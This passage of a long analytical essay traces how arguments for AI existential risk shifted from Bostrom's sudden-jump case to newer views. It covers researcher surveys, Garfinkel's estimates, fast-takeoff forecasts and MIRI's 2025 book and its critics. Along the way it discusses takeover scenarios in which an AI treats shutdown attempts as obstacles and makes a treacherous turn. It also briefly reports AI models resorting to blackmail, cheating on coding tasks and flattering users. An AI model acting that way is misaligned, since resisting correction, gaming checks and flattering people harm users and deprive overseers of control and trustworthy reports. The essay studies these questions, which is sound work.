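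The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, so none dominated, and the median for "other" was 20%. But individual researchers disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of researchers gave at least three of the options 10% or less. Researchers were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median researcher gave half the probability to the three scenarios about misaligned AI combined, so the old concern with alignment was still the largest.

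The team also asked how researchers' views had changed since they entered the field. Of those who replied, 69% had lowered their probability for the scenario named after Bostrom's book. This is the best evidence that individuals changed their minds, and it counts against Daniel's impression that few did. It doesn't show that they rejected a sudden jump, because the probabilities had to add up to 100%. A researcher who came to take war or misuse more seriously had to lower something else, even if they found Bostrom's scenario as plausible as before.

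A survey of people in a field also leaves out those who have quit. Suppose that 100 people join because of the classic argument and half of them later reject it. Of those 50, 20 find another reason to stay, and 30 stop giving AI priority and leave. A survey of the remaining 70 would show that 20 had changed their reasons and that all 70 still gave AI priority. The pattern that worried Ngo, in which the reasons change but the conclusion doesn't, can therefore appear in a field whose members respond sensibly to criticism. How much of the pattern this explains depends on how many people left, which neither the survey nor the testimony shows.

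Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind under "other", and most of these scenarios had no public write-up. "Other", the option with the highest median, therefore included arguments that critics could not examine.

By 2024, researchers had at least written more of the arguments down. That year, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, set out each argument in numbered steps, with objections and the names of people who had discussed it favourably. The paper's first argument is close to Bostrom's, but none of its steps requires a sudden jump. A separate argument is that events could move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.

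Some of the "newer" reasons are years old. According to AI Impacts, the argument about competition goes back to a 2001 discussion by Hanson, and the argument that people will hand over most decisions to better-informed machines goes back to Christiano in 2014. These dates support explanation C for those two arguments. AI Impacts also warned that the ten arguments often do not use independent evidence, and that some describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms.

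The list includes no survey of researchers, but AI Impacts did try the arguments on the American public. It ran four rounds of what *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls a "small and scrappy poll", and found the results very confusing. Readers of an online forum also voted on the list. In the discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader was surprised that the appeal to expert opinion was the least compelling. Another answered that five years earlier, someone could have used the same kind of argument to claim that experts agreed there was little danger. The first reader still thought the experts' shift towards seeing AI as quite risky was important evidence. Karnofsky had faced the same problem. He first took the experts' silence as evidence against the risk, and later decided that it was no evidence at all.

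Surveys of AI experts in general are hard to interpret. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who find the first argument weak may stop reading, so that the well-informed are mostly those whom it persuaded. The same pattern would appear in many subjects that only believers study in depth, including subjects where the believers are wrong.

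*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer and larger survey, in which 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The survey did not ask for the likely cause of a single catastrophe, but the experts expected the most severe harm over the next five years from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power and false information. Most of these are misuse or structural risks. Dangerous capabilities might include those a misaligned system would use, but none of the five is a conflict between an AI's goals and ours.

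The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if society carried on as usual. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which is a much lower bar than existential catastrophe. These experts also came from a wider group than the safety researchers who replied in 2020, so comparing the two surveys can't show a trend. The later survey does show that people outside AI safety now share concerns about misuse and competition, so it is unlikely that safety researchers simply invented those reasons to protect their priority.

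### The return of fast takeoff

If evidence moved people away from the idea of a fast takeoff, then evidence that progress is accelerating should move them back towards it. Such evidence now exists. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 that length was about an hour, and METR's work on more recent models shows it doubling about every four months.

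A version of the fast-takeoff argument has returned too. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years and become profoundly more capable as a result.

If people were following the evidence, one would expect the argument to return, but this is a weak test by itself because someone looking for reasons to worry would also welcome the new measurements. The test would be stronger if researchers who had turned against a fast takeoff around 2018 now changed their minds again. The earlier change is also somewhat reassuring. Garfinkel remembered people becoming less confident in sudden progress and early AGI, and less gloomy overall. People who only wanted support for their fears would have had little reason to give these ideas up.

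New evidence explains the return of arguments for fast takeoff better than it explains the earlier move away from them. People who expect a fast takeoff can now point to new measurements, whereas Garfinkel found little new evidence behind the earlier change and attributed much of it to people finally noticing old arguments.

The revived argument also differs from the original, because the forecasters said their model had no discontinuities. They compared progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though the height barely changes from one millimetre to the next.

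Whether very fast but continuous progress can replace the sudden jump in Bostrom's argument depends on whether it keeps accelerating. At METR's rate, a developer six months behind the leader would have systems able to complete tasks about a third as long. That ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does. If the doubling time fell to one month, the leader's systems could complete tasks 64 times as long as those of a developer six months behind. Task length doesn't measure power, so we can't tell from these figures when one project could dominate the rest. But they illustrate why a self-improvement loop matters more to the classic argument than fast progress alone.

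Faster progress also leaves people less time to learn from failures, though still some, and they have already seen weaker systems misbehave. The forecasters have therefore brought back part of Bostrom's reason for thinking that people could not correct their mistakes, but not the single leap from a harmless system to an unstoppable one.

Other researchers still rejected a fast takeoff in 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought that people would automate AI research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement began. The forecasters didn't expect a single moment either, so the dispute was over speed and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, which spreads slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They had examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's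 behaviour, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

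The AI Futures Project replied that these examples came from cautious institutions, and that the boldest users would determine how quickly AI was adopted. Hospitals had been slow to buy prediction tools, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the forecasters saw no reason for a machine to need decades of experience. They also argued that slow adoption elsewhere would matter little at first, because AI companies can use their own systems immediately and under few rules.

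METR's measurements bear mainly on this last point, since most of its tasks involve software. They make it more plausible that AI will speed up AI research, but give little evidence about how quickly hospitals or courts will trust AI. Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, so they could accept METR's figures and still expect AI to change the world gradually.

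## The view that confidence should fall but AI should stay a priority

In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in July 2020, Garfinkel said that people who had noticed the flaws in the classic argument should think an AI catastrophe much less likely than before but still count AI among the best things to work on.

Garfinkel had taken up the subject after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found its story of a single system causing havoc quite convincing. By the time of the interview he saw little reason to expect a sudden jump, and he doubted that engineers would build a very capable system first and choose its goals afterwards. He also thought Bostrom had moved too quickly from the claim that most goals would make an AI dangerous to the claim that the AI people build will probably be dangerous. The same reasoning would imply that airliners fly with open windows, because most possible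 designs have at least one window open. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI*, a video response, objected that several of the arguments he criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence*. Garfinkel had described his target as a wider class of arguments, including Yudkowsky's essays, so the objection concerns his fairness to Bostrom more than whether the arguments work.

Garfinkel found the newer arguments more plausible, but he thought many of them came down to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". His example was Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Hanson had replied that the post described what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone relies on a worker whose interests differ from theirs and whom they can't fully monitor, such as a mechanic who charges for repairs the car doesn't need. Christiano's agents were much cleverer, but Hanson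 saw nothing in the economic literature to suggest that a cleverer agent is worse for the customer. Christiano answered, and then the exchange fizzled out. Garfinkel did not take a side in the interview, but it bothered him that a debate people might stake their careers on had stopped at a ten-minute post and a five-minute reply.

He said he would not have felt comfortable encouraging people to give millions of dollars or change careers if the whole case had rested on such posts. He asked how people would feel if the case for worrying about climate change depended on a few blog posts, some conversations and one book that many of its readers had moved away from.

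### A proof with a doubtful step

Garfinkel compared his position to that of someone who reads a published mathematical proof and finds an assumption that looks wrong and a place where some steps seem to be missing. The theorem may still be true. Perhaps the proof never needed the assumption, or another would do in its place, or someone can fill in the missing steps. But the reader can no longer say that anyone has proved it. Garfinkel thought people should respond to the classic argument in the same way, by putting a lot of resources into finding out whether AI poses an existential risk and what form it would take, without treating the matter as settled.

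The comparison understates the damage. Mathematicians often believe a theorem long before anyone proves it, because they have checked many cases or because it fits with other results, and a failed proof doesn't weaken those reasons. Nobody had cases of superintelligent AI to check. For Garfinkel and many people he knew, the classic argument had been the main reason to think a catastrophe was likely at all, so losing it had to lower their confidence a good deal.

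Garfinkel also thought that people overestimate how easily they would spot a flaw in this kind of argument. The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued in a few steps that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that he was wrong, but according to Garfinkel nobody could say clearly why until about 1900, when mathematicians had the right concepts. Arguments about future AI use imprecise concepts such as intelligence and goals, and their conclusion, unlike Zeno's, is not obviously false, so a flaw could go unnoticed for a long time. Garfinkel therefore gave some weight to blunt objections, such as that engineers normally solve safety problems as they go along.

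Garfinkel wrote on one of his slides that people who had only recently noticed important problems with the classic arguments should also worry about their ability to assess new ones. Dai objected to the slide, saying that he and others had seen the problems long before. But the warning still applies to anyone who accepted the classic argument without seeing them, including many who changed careers because of it.

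### What a tenfold drop leaves

Garfinkel told 80,000 Hours that his probability of an existential accident had fallen to roughly a tenth of what it was. He had become more concerned about other ways AI could shape the distant future, but not by enough to make up for the drop. In the online discussion that followed, Sammy Martin inferred from Garfinkel's new estimate of 0.1% to 1% for the next century that Garfinkel's earlier one must have been 1% to 10%. Garfinkel agreed that this sounded reasonable, and added that someone who fully accepted the classic argument might well go much higher than 10%.

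He said his views would hardly change if he learned that nothing in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth anything, because his remaining worry rested on a much more general argument. He argued that AI systems already have safety problems, that future systems will probably be far more powerful and have far more responsibility, and that the damage from a failure may grow with both.

This argument is hard to refute because it rests on so few assumptions, but for the same reason it can't support a high probability. It would have applied equally to aircraft, which became larger and faster for decades while flying became much safer. More powerful systems can do more harm when they fail, but how often they fail depends on what engineers learn over time. Garfinkel's range of 0.1% to 1% seems about as high a probability as the argument can support.

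Even a 0.1% chance of human extinction would amount to about 8 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today. Garfinkel thought his figures were more than high enough to justify a lot of work. In a passage added to the end of the interview, he pointed out that more had been spent on making and marketing *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 animated film, than had ever been spent on AI safety and governance research aimed at the long term. He said such research deserved at least five times the film's budget. His doubts were about the narrower question of whether people trying to protect the long-term future should put AI ahead of pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

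### Where AI would rank

Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of existential risk over the next century can help show whether AI would stay a priority if its risk were lower. Someone could accept all of them except the 1 in 10 for AI. Cutting that figure tenfold gives 1 in 100, the top of Garfinkel's range, and cutting it a hundredfold gives 1 in 1,000, the bottom.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | AI cut tenfold | AI cut a hundredfold |
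|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the estimated risk from AI is cut tenfold, AI is still ten times as likely as nuclear war or climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, but it falls well behind engineered pandemics. Any cut of more than threefold would put it behind pandemics. At the bottom of Garfinkel's range, it would be level with nuclear war and climate change. On these figures, AI remains a priority but is no longer the top one.

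Garfinkel might not have accepted that ranking. He said that AI was the only one of Ord's estimates he meaningfully disagreed with, but he would probably lower the other figures for man-made dangers too. He thought it seemed very hard to kill virtually everyone, and pointed out that civilisations had recovered from collapses as severe as the fall of the Roman Empire. If he also cut the estimate for engineered pandemics tenfold, to 1 in 300, AI would rank first again. He admitted that he hadn't thought enough about future biological weapons to be confident. AI's rank therefore depends on whether people examine the case for other dangers as sceptically as Garfinkel examined the case for AI, and few people had done so.

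Work on a smaller risk can also be as valuable as work on a larger one. With AI risk at 1 in 100 and pandemic risk at 1 in 30, AI work would be just as valuable as pandemic work if the same effort removed 3.3 times as large a share of the risk. That could easily be true of a field with very few people in it, because the first researchers usually take on the most useful problems. Garfinkel relied partly on this argument, which gets weaker as more people and money enter the field.

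### Who should change careers

Garfinkel's lower confidence most clearly affected the career advice he was willing to give. He thought a machine learning researcher who cared about the long-term future would probably do well to work on alignment, and that people who already had careers in governance and a strong interest in computing should consider AI governance. But he would have been uncomfortable urging people to switch to AI if they were drawn to biology and leaning towards work on pandemics, or if they were studying how to design better institutions or prevent the worst effects of climate change. He worried that the effective altruism community sometimes gave people the impression that AI was so much more important than everything else that they should drop other good work for it.

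Lower confidence in AI risk would change some people's choices but not others'. Suppose extra work is equally effective against AI risk and engineered pandemics, and a biologist would get twice as much done on pandemics as on AI. On Ord's original figures, AI is three times as dangerous as pandemics, so the biologist should switch to AI. If the AI figure is cut tenfold, pandemics are 3.3 times as dangerous as AI, and the biologist should stay. A machine learning researcher should choose AI on the original figures, and should still choose it after the cut if they would get more than 3.3 times as much done on AI as on pandemics, which is easy to believe of someone who would have to retrain as a biologist.

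### How much beliefs change decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, doubted that any of this mattered very much. In the 2020 discussion he was considering writing a defence of what Garfinkel called sudden emergence, the idea that one very capable system will appear abruptly, but he wasn't sure it was worth the time. He asked what people would do differently if he tripled the probability everyone gave it. Garfinkel replied that it was one of the biggest influences on how worried people were. He hoped that a threefold change would affect how much attention effective altruists gave to AI, though he had no concrete picture of how.

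Kokotajlo thought it should change what people do by no more than about 10%. After considering how many others were working on a problem, how easy it was to make progress and what they were good at, perhaps 90% of people would have the same best choice as before. Some work is also useful whether or not the jump comes. He said he was very uncertain about all this.

A simple calculation mostly supports him. It uses hypothetical chances of catastrophe of 30% if there is a sudden jump and 2% if there isn't, and compares the overall chance with Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics.

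| Chance of a sudden jump | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Compared with pandemics at 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | Lower |
| 6% | 3.7% | Higher |
| 10% | 4.8% | Higher |
| 30% | 10.4% | Higher |

Raising the estimated AI risk from 10% to 30% leaves AI in first place, so someone who works on the most dangerous thing would carry on as before. Raising it from 2% to 6% changes which danger ranks first. For people who work on one cause, a threefold change in belief therefore matters only if they were already close to switching. It should matter more to a large funder, who can support several causes and move a tenth of the budget between them.

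But small changes add up. Someone whose belief in a sudden jump falls from 30% to 10%, then to about 3%, then to about 1%, could decide each time that a threefold drop was too small to act on. They would end up nearly thirty times less confident without ever having reconsidered their career. Garfinkel's own drop was about tenfold. One listener wrote that they had put the chance this century of a takeoff lasting under six months at about 50% just after reading *Superintelligence*, 10–30% before hearing the interview, and 5–20% afterwards. The interview changed their estimate only slightly, but the total drop since reading Bostrom was large enough to be worth acting on.

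### Priorities that no probability can change

Someone can lose much of their confidence in the case for AI risk, keep AI as a priority, and still be responding to evidence, as long as some further loss would change their mind. In his 2019 piece, Adamczewski described some people who prioritised AI because they thought a sudden jump was probable, and others whose reasons had nothing to do with a jump. A third group was moved by the possibility of a jump but didn't much care how likely it was, because they saw no other plausible way to affect the distant future. One reader replied that he had left out a group that was probably large, who thought a jump was unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, but likely enough to prepare for. These people would turn to something else if a jump came to seem even less likely.

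People in that last group can say at what probability they would stop prioritizing AI. Someone who sees no alternative to AI can't, because no evidence about AI would make another cause look better. They could still respond to evidence about the alternatives, and some was available. By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics are a large threat to the distant future. Garfinkel also thought well of broader efforts, such as improving values and institutions. Some of these might have lasting effects, and some would help against several dangers at once. The argument that the future is so valuable that any chance of protecting it is enough would justify work on any danger with a probability above zero, so it gives no reason to choose AI.

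A similar problem can arise with people's estimates of their own influence. In the discussion, someone raised the argument that people have more influence over the outcome if AI arrives suddenly. Garfinkel thought it at least plausible that researchers would do the most good by preparing for a sudden jump even if it was not very likely, but the idea made him somewhat uncomfortable for reasons he hadn't fully worked out. One good reason for discomfort is that whenever the probability of a jump falls, a person can keep the same priority by assuming they would have more influence if one happened. Nobody can measure that influence, so nobody could show that the assumption is wrong.

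### Garfinkel in 2023

In May 2023, in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in the "low to mid single digits" per cent. That was still lower than most estimates in his field, but several times higher than his range in 2020. He stressed that nobody had a reliable method for choosing a starting estimate or for deciding how far the odd behaviour of current chatbots should move it.

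By then other people had done some of the work he had asked for. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson had examined Hanson's objection to Christiano, and their conclusion persuaded Garfinkel. Carlsmith (2021), in a full report titled *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had set out the case for worrying about misaligned AI in six premises. Garfinkel thought the arguments were considerably more developed than in 2016 but still not extremely strong. He still expected closer examination to make people less worried, but he gave perhaps a 10% chance that the arguments were like a valid proof with some gaps. If the repaired argument implied a 40% risk, that 10% chance would contribute 4% by itself, which is close to his new estimate.

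One reason for Garfinkel's relative optimism was that developers can penalise an AI for violence throughout its training. Evolution penalised violence in humans only inconsistently, since killing was sometimes advantageous, yet most people still have a strong aversion to killing. The aversion even extends to cases that evolution never penalised, such as killing a chimpanzee. Others fear that a system trained this way could still make a treacherous turn. Garfinkel did not think developers should rely on his more hopeful view.

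His reasons for ranking safety first had also changed. In 2020 he had written that more gradual AI progress would make political instability and lasting bad outcomes more important relative to safety failures. In 2023 he still thought some of those other harms were more likely. He thought there was more than a 10% chance, for instance, that democracy would suffer once AI could do the work of the police and most people's labour lost its value. But he put safety first because he could see how to help, through more research, more testing and less haste. Competition between states seemed much harder to influence. He compared it to the spread of farming, where even a ban that held for 5,000 years would have failed as soon as somebody started planting.

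Garfinkel therefore kept AI as a priority, but his main reason changed from how likely a catastrophe is to how much people can do about it. He had already suggested in 2020 that safety problems were easier to work on, so he didn't invent this reason to defend his conclusion. But his priority now depends less on the probability of catastrophe and more on whether safety work succeeds. If developers went on releasing systems with serious faults that researchers had failed to find or fix, he would have less reason to put safety first, even if a catastrophe came to look more likely.

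## The view that the original argument still holds, and the objection that it should have changed

Garfinkel lowered his estimate of the risk because of flaws in the classic argument. Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to develop that argument, saw no need to lower his. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) will kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it using methods like today's. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay that Rob Bensinger and colleagues wrote independently of the book, makes the same case step by step. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon take drastic action.

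### What they kept and what they restated

Critics attacked the classic claim that a rational agent must act like a maximiser, and MIRI now bases its argument on what difficult work requires. To finish a long task when unexpected things happen, a system has to be good at changing its plans and has to keep going when something blocks it. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes tactics whenever an opponent thwarts it but always keeps trying to win. A more general system with the same persistence would treat people who tried to switch it off or change its goal as obstacles.

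MIRI still thinks that nobody could write down a goal that captures human values, but now sees a bigger problem in getting any chosen goal into a system at all, which Ngo called target loading. Developers can't look inside a trained network to check what it is trying to do. Like Ngo, MIRI draws on evolution, and adds that a taste for sweet and fatty food was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AIs similar proxies for what their developers wanted, and expects these to stop matching the developers' aims once the AIs become much more capable.

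| Step | Classic argument | Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves | One system's abilities jump suddenly | A jump is likely, but the conclusion doesn't need one |
| Why an AI would pursue goals | Any other pattern of choice is irrational | Long, difficult tasks require persistence |
| Why the goals would be wrong | Nobody can write down human values precisely | Developers can't put a chosen goal into a network |
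| Why the AI would seek power | Power helps with nearly every goal | Unchanged |
| Why people couldn't correct it | One project gains a decisive lead over its rivals | One or more AIs gain a decisive lead over people, who must get alignment right the first time |

Only one of the five steps is unchanged, so even the people who stand by the original argument have revised most of it. They have also kept a weak inference. MIRI writes that most goals an AI could have would be very bad for people, and compares humanity's prospects to a lottery in which most tickets lose. Garfinkel's point about airliners with open windows applies to this inference as much as it did to Bostrom's. MIRI's better reason for expecting bad goals is its account of training, so much of the 90% depends on whether that account is right.

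### Whether the argument still needs a sudden jump

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on a fast takeoff. Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, but she disagreed when Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't need one. She pointed out that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it, yet later tells readers that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, she argued, people will get more than one. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AIs would pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but Collier noted that they had spent a good while in between.

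In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials), Max Harms took Yudkowsky's side. He said one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that its core arguments don't need an intelligence explosion. The book's long story about a fictional AI called Sable was written to show this. Sable can't improve itself much because it can't be sure a smarter successor would share its goals, but it still defeats humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they could have told the story with thousands of AIs, all waiting for the right day.

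Harms illustrated the single-shot problem by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers' extensive knowledge of spacecraft helps, but they still get only one attempt, because failure is global and permanent. Failed takeover attempts by weaker AIs would teach people something, but would not give anyone practice with an AI that could succeed.

He is right that there has to be a first system capable of winning, however slowly people approach it. But the asteroid comparison doesn't show how likely the attempt is to fail. That depends on how much the first dangerous system resembles the ones before it, which Harms called a hard call. Anyone who agrees needs another reason to be nearly certain of disaster. Harms's reason, offered on Yudkowsky's behalf, is that the problem is extremely difficult and civilisation is not competent enough to solve it. That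 could be true, but few people outside MIRI are 90% sure of it.

Harms also agreed that slower progress would help. If so, the speed of progress has to affect the estimate. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 98% with a sudden jump and 70% without one. If they are 90% sure of a jump, their overall estimate is 95%. If they become only 50% sure, it should fall to 84%, which is still alarming. They can lose confidence in the jump and keep the same estimate only if they think a gradual transition is just as deadly as a sudden one.

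In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had put it too strongly when she said the whole book depends on an intelligence explosion. She stood by the narrower claim that its story makes sense only if the first AGI differs radically from the systems before it. This brought her and Harms closer together, but they still disagree about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

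Some defenders avoid the dispute by still expecting a sudden jump in capability. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly, in one place, into an unprepared world. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core which nobody has discovered yet, and that the human brain shows such a thing is possible. Anyone who believes this can set aside the gradual progress of language models, since they expect the danger to come from a different kind of AI, but they also lose any support those models might have given the argument.

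### A fear older than the technology

In a chapter the novelist George Eliot published in 1879, the narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves until natural selection drives people "altogether out of the field". The narrator's friend Trost answers that machines will always need people to build them and read their results. A 2025 forum post, *AI Doomerism in 1879*, reprinted the chapter and started an argument about the basis for modern fears of AI.

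People worried about AI say both that others anticipated the danger long ago and that their case rests on a technical understanding of today's systems. One commenter, apparently Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, saw a tension between these claims. He argued that if somebody could see the core of the worry in 1879, it can't depend in any deep way on the details of machine learning, and that perhaps it comes from a feeling that artificial life is bad and biological life good.

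Another reader answered that Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without understanding aerodynamics, and that this does not weaken the Wright brothers' reasons for believing theirs would fly. The reader argued that the idea that something cleverer than people might displace them is simple, that Alan Turing had it too, and that knowledge of machine learning then raises or lowers the probability of it happening. Language models had made this reader somewhat more hopeful, and they became somewhat more worried when developers began training AIs on long tasks, so they ended up roughly where they started.

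Barnett accepted that nobody needs much evidence to call a catastrophe possible. His question was about people who think one is more likely than not. Suppose someone could reach a 5% probability of catastrophe by general reasoning available in the nineteenth century, and studying deep learning then raised it to 95%. Their fear would rest mainly on deep learning. But if general reasoning had already taken them to 95%, they shouldn't present their fear as resting mainly on deep learning.

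Another reply is that the chance of AGI arriving soon is separate from the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose someone is 80% sure, from general reasoning, that AGI would end badly if it came soon, and better AI systems then raise their chance of its coming soon from 10% to 60%. Their chance of a catastrophe soon rises from 8% to 48%, although they have learned nothing about how neural networks work. Barnett objected that people had always expected AGI eventually, so an earlier date alone is no reason to think it will end in catastrophe. That is a good objection unless preparation takes time. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, so on its view an earlier date does make catastrophe more likely.

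Other readers complained that he had confused the history of a belief with its justification. A sentence about "current techniques" on a book's cover doesn't explain how its authors came to their views, and an old origin doesn't discredit a belief. Many Victorians presumably thought that tools always serve their owners, but a researcher who now expects AI to be safe for technical reasons isn't merely repeating them.

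These replies are enough to show that a worry isn't ungrounded just because it is old. Eliot's chapter is also a poor example. Her machines displace people because they are better adapted, not because anyone gave them the wrong goals, and people grow feeble from having nothing to do. That is closer to the structural worries than to Yudkowsky's. Her narrator doesn't believe the scenario, and says of his premises that "Nobody really holds them."

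Barnett's point about probability still holds, and some of his opponents came close to granting it. One said that technical details of current systems are about as relevant to a superintelligence as beetle neurons are to the behaviour of a modern government. Another compared the danger to a flood, in which people need to know which way the water is coming and have little use for hydrodynamics. People who think this way can't also count facts about today's AI as strong support for their argument.

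Collier made the same criticism with better evidence. She wrote that Yudkowsky had already concluded by 2006 that an AI would have strange and uncontrollable values, when he still assumed that programmers would design it by hand. He reasoned then that its values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. He and Soares now reach the same conclusion from the opposite premise, that developers grow AIs rather than design them. Soares still held the older argument in 2022. If that argument is sound, how people build weaker systems hardly matters, and a chapter on the subject adds little.

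She also thought that the new facts might point the other way. Developers train language models on human writing, which carries human values and habits of thought. Chatbots that flatter their users into dependence do so for an ordinary reason, since flattery keeps people coming back. She found that people had already raised, in 2008, all five objections that Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their chapter on why an AI would kill everyone. She complained that Yudkowsky and Soares cite facts about present AI when these help and rely on pure reasoning when they don't.

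Yudkowsky has changed his conclusion once. In 2000 he founded what is now MIRI to build a superintelligence, and he only later set out to prevent one. He has also admitted that he was wrong to doubt neural networks. But he reversed his position before most of the classic argument existed, and his error about neural networks did not change his view of the danger.

### Whether anything could show the theory wrong

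Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of Mechanize, took the complaint further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They asked for a theory that makes testable predictions about the AIs that come before superintelligence, and said Yudkowsky and Soares had none. They did not ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

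Yudkowsky and Soares reply in advance that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence, since developers trained it to sound friendly and many different goals could lead it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same could be said of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, but they argue it is silly to take that possibility seriously without some specific sign of a plot. However, we already understand people's motives fairly well from a very large number of cases, and nobody has comparable background knowledge about AIs.

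The book's online appendix does cite present systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, another Claude model cheating on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok praising Hitler, and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. The two authors say these look just like the work of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are thoroughly human.

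Whichever label fits, the list creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares, because it can support their theory only if finding no such behaviour would have counted against it. Suppose their theory implies a 50% chance that AIs of this generation will do such things, and a more optimistic theory implies 10%. The behaviour is then five times as likely under their theory, so seeing it should move someone from even odds to 83% confidence in that theory. If researchers had looked and found nothing, the same person should have dropped to 36%. One reader doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares would have changed their minds if none of these incidents had happened. If that is right, the incidents shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in their theory now.

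The critics have a similar problem. If they treat every bad behaviour by an AI as merely human, and every good one as a sign of safety, it is hard to see what a present system could do to worry them.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answered the essay almost line by line. S.K. argued that some AI behaviour doesn't look human, such as one version of ChatGPT's obsession with spirals, which it passed on to its users. Grok's outburst didn't need a hostile user to provoke it, because it followed an instruction from the company's own staff not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. S.K. added that human drives wouldn't be reassuring anyway, given what ordinary Germans came to support in the 1930s. On the absence of plots, S.K. replied that no existing AI could survive on its own or take over, so none had anything to gain by trying.

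That last reply is reasonable, but accepting it means granting much of the charge. If weak systems would behave well whether or not the theory is true, their good behaviour is almost no evidence either way, and we are left with the theoretical argument.

Barnett and colleagues think that argument is weak too. Evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds very little of what the brain ends up containing, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, since people who grow up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is wrong reliably come to think so too. Replying to a repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that developers adjust every connection using a simple scoring rule, which would easily fit into DNA and which they choose largely by seeing what works. Developers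 can change every connection this way without knowing which changes to make.

Others in the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. They argued that if someone can describe a strategy a capable system would use to deceive its trainers, that is a reason for concern even if no current system could carry it out. One reader thought the dispute about alien goals was beside the point, because a single human with enormous power and ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

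Some also argue that the charge applies to both sides. People who warned about AI did make risky claims that separated them from those who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes or would never be more than a passive tool, but none that separate them from people who expect the same powerful AI and think it will turn out well. The optimists have made none that separate them from the pessimists either. Critics answer that whoever makes the more sweeping claim bears the heavier burden. This seems right to me only in a limited sense. A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true, but holding it with great confidence looks suspicious. The charge therefore weakens MIRI's 90% estimate much more than it weakens the view that the danger deserves attention.

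### Amodei's milder version

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared. It might have hostile goals, help terrorists, make a dictator unbeatable, destabilize the world economy, or change everything so fast that societies couldn't cope. The list covers the same ground as Adamczewski's in 2019, with misalignment now one danger among several.

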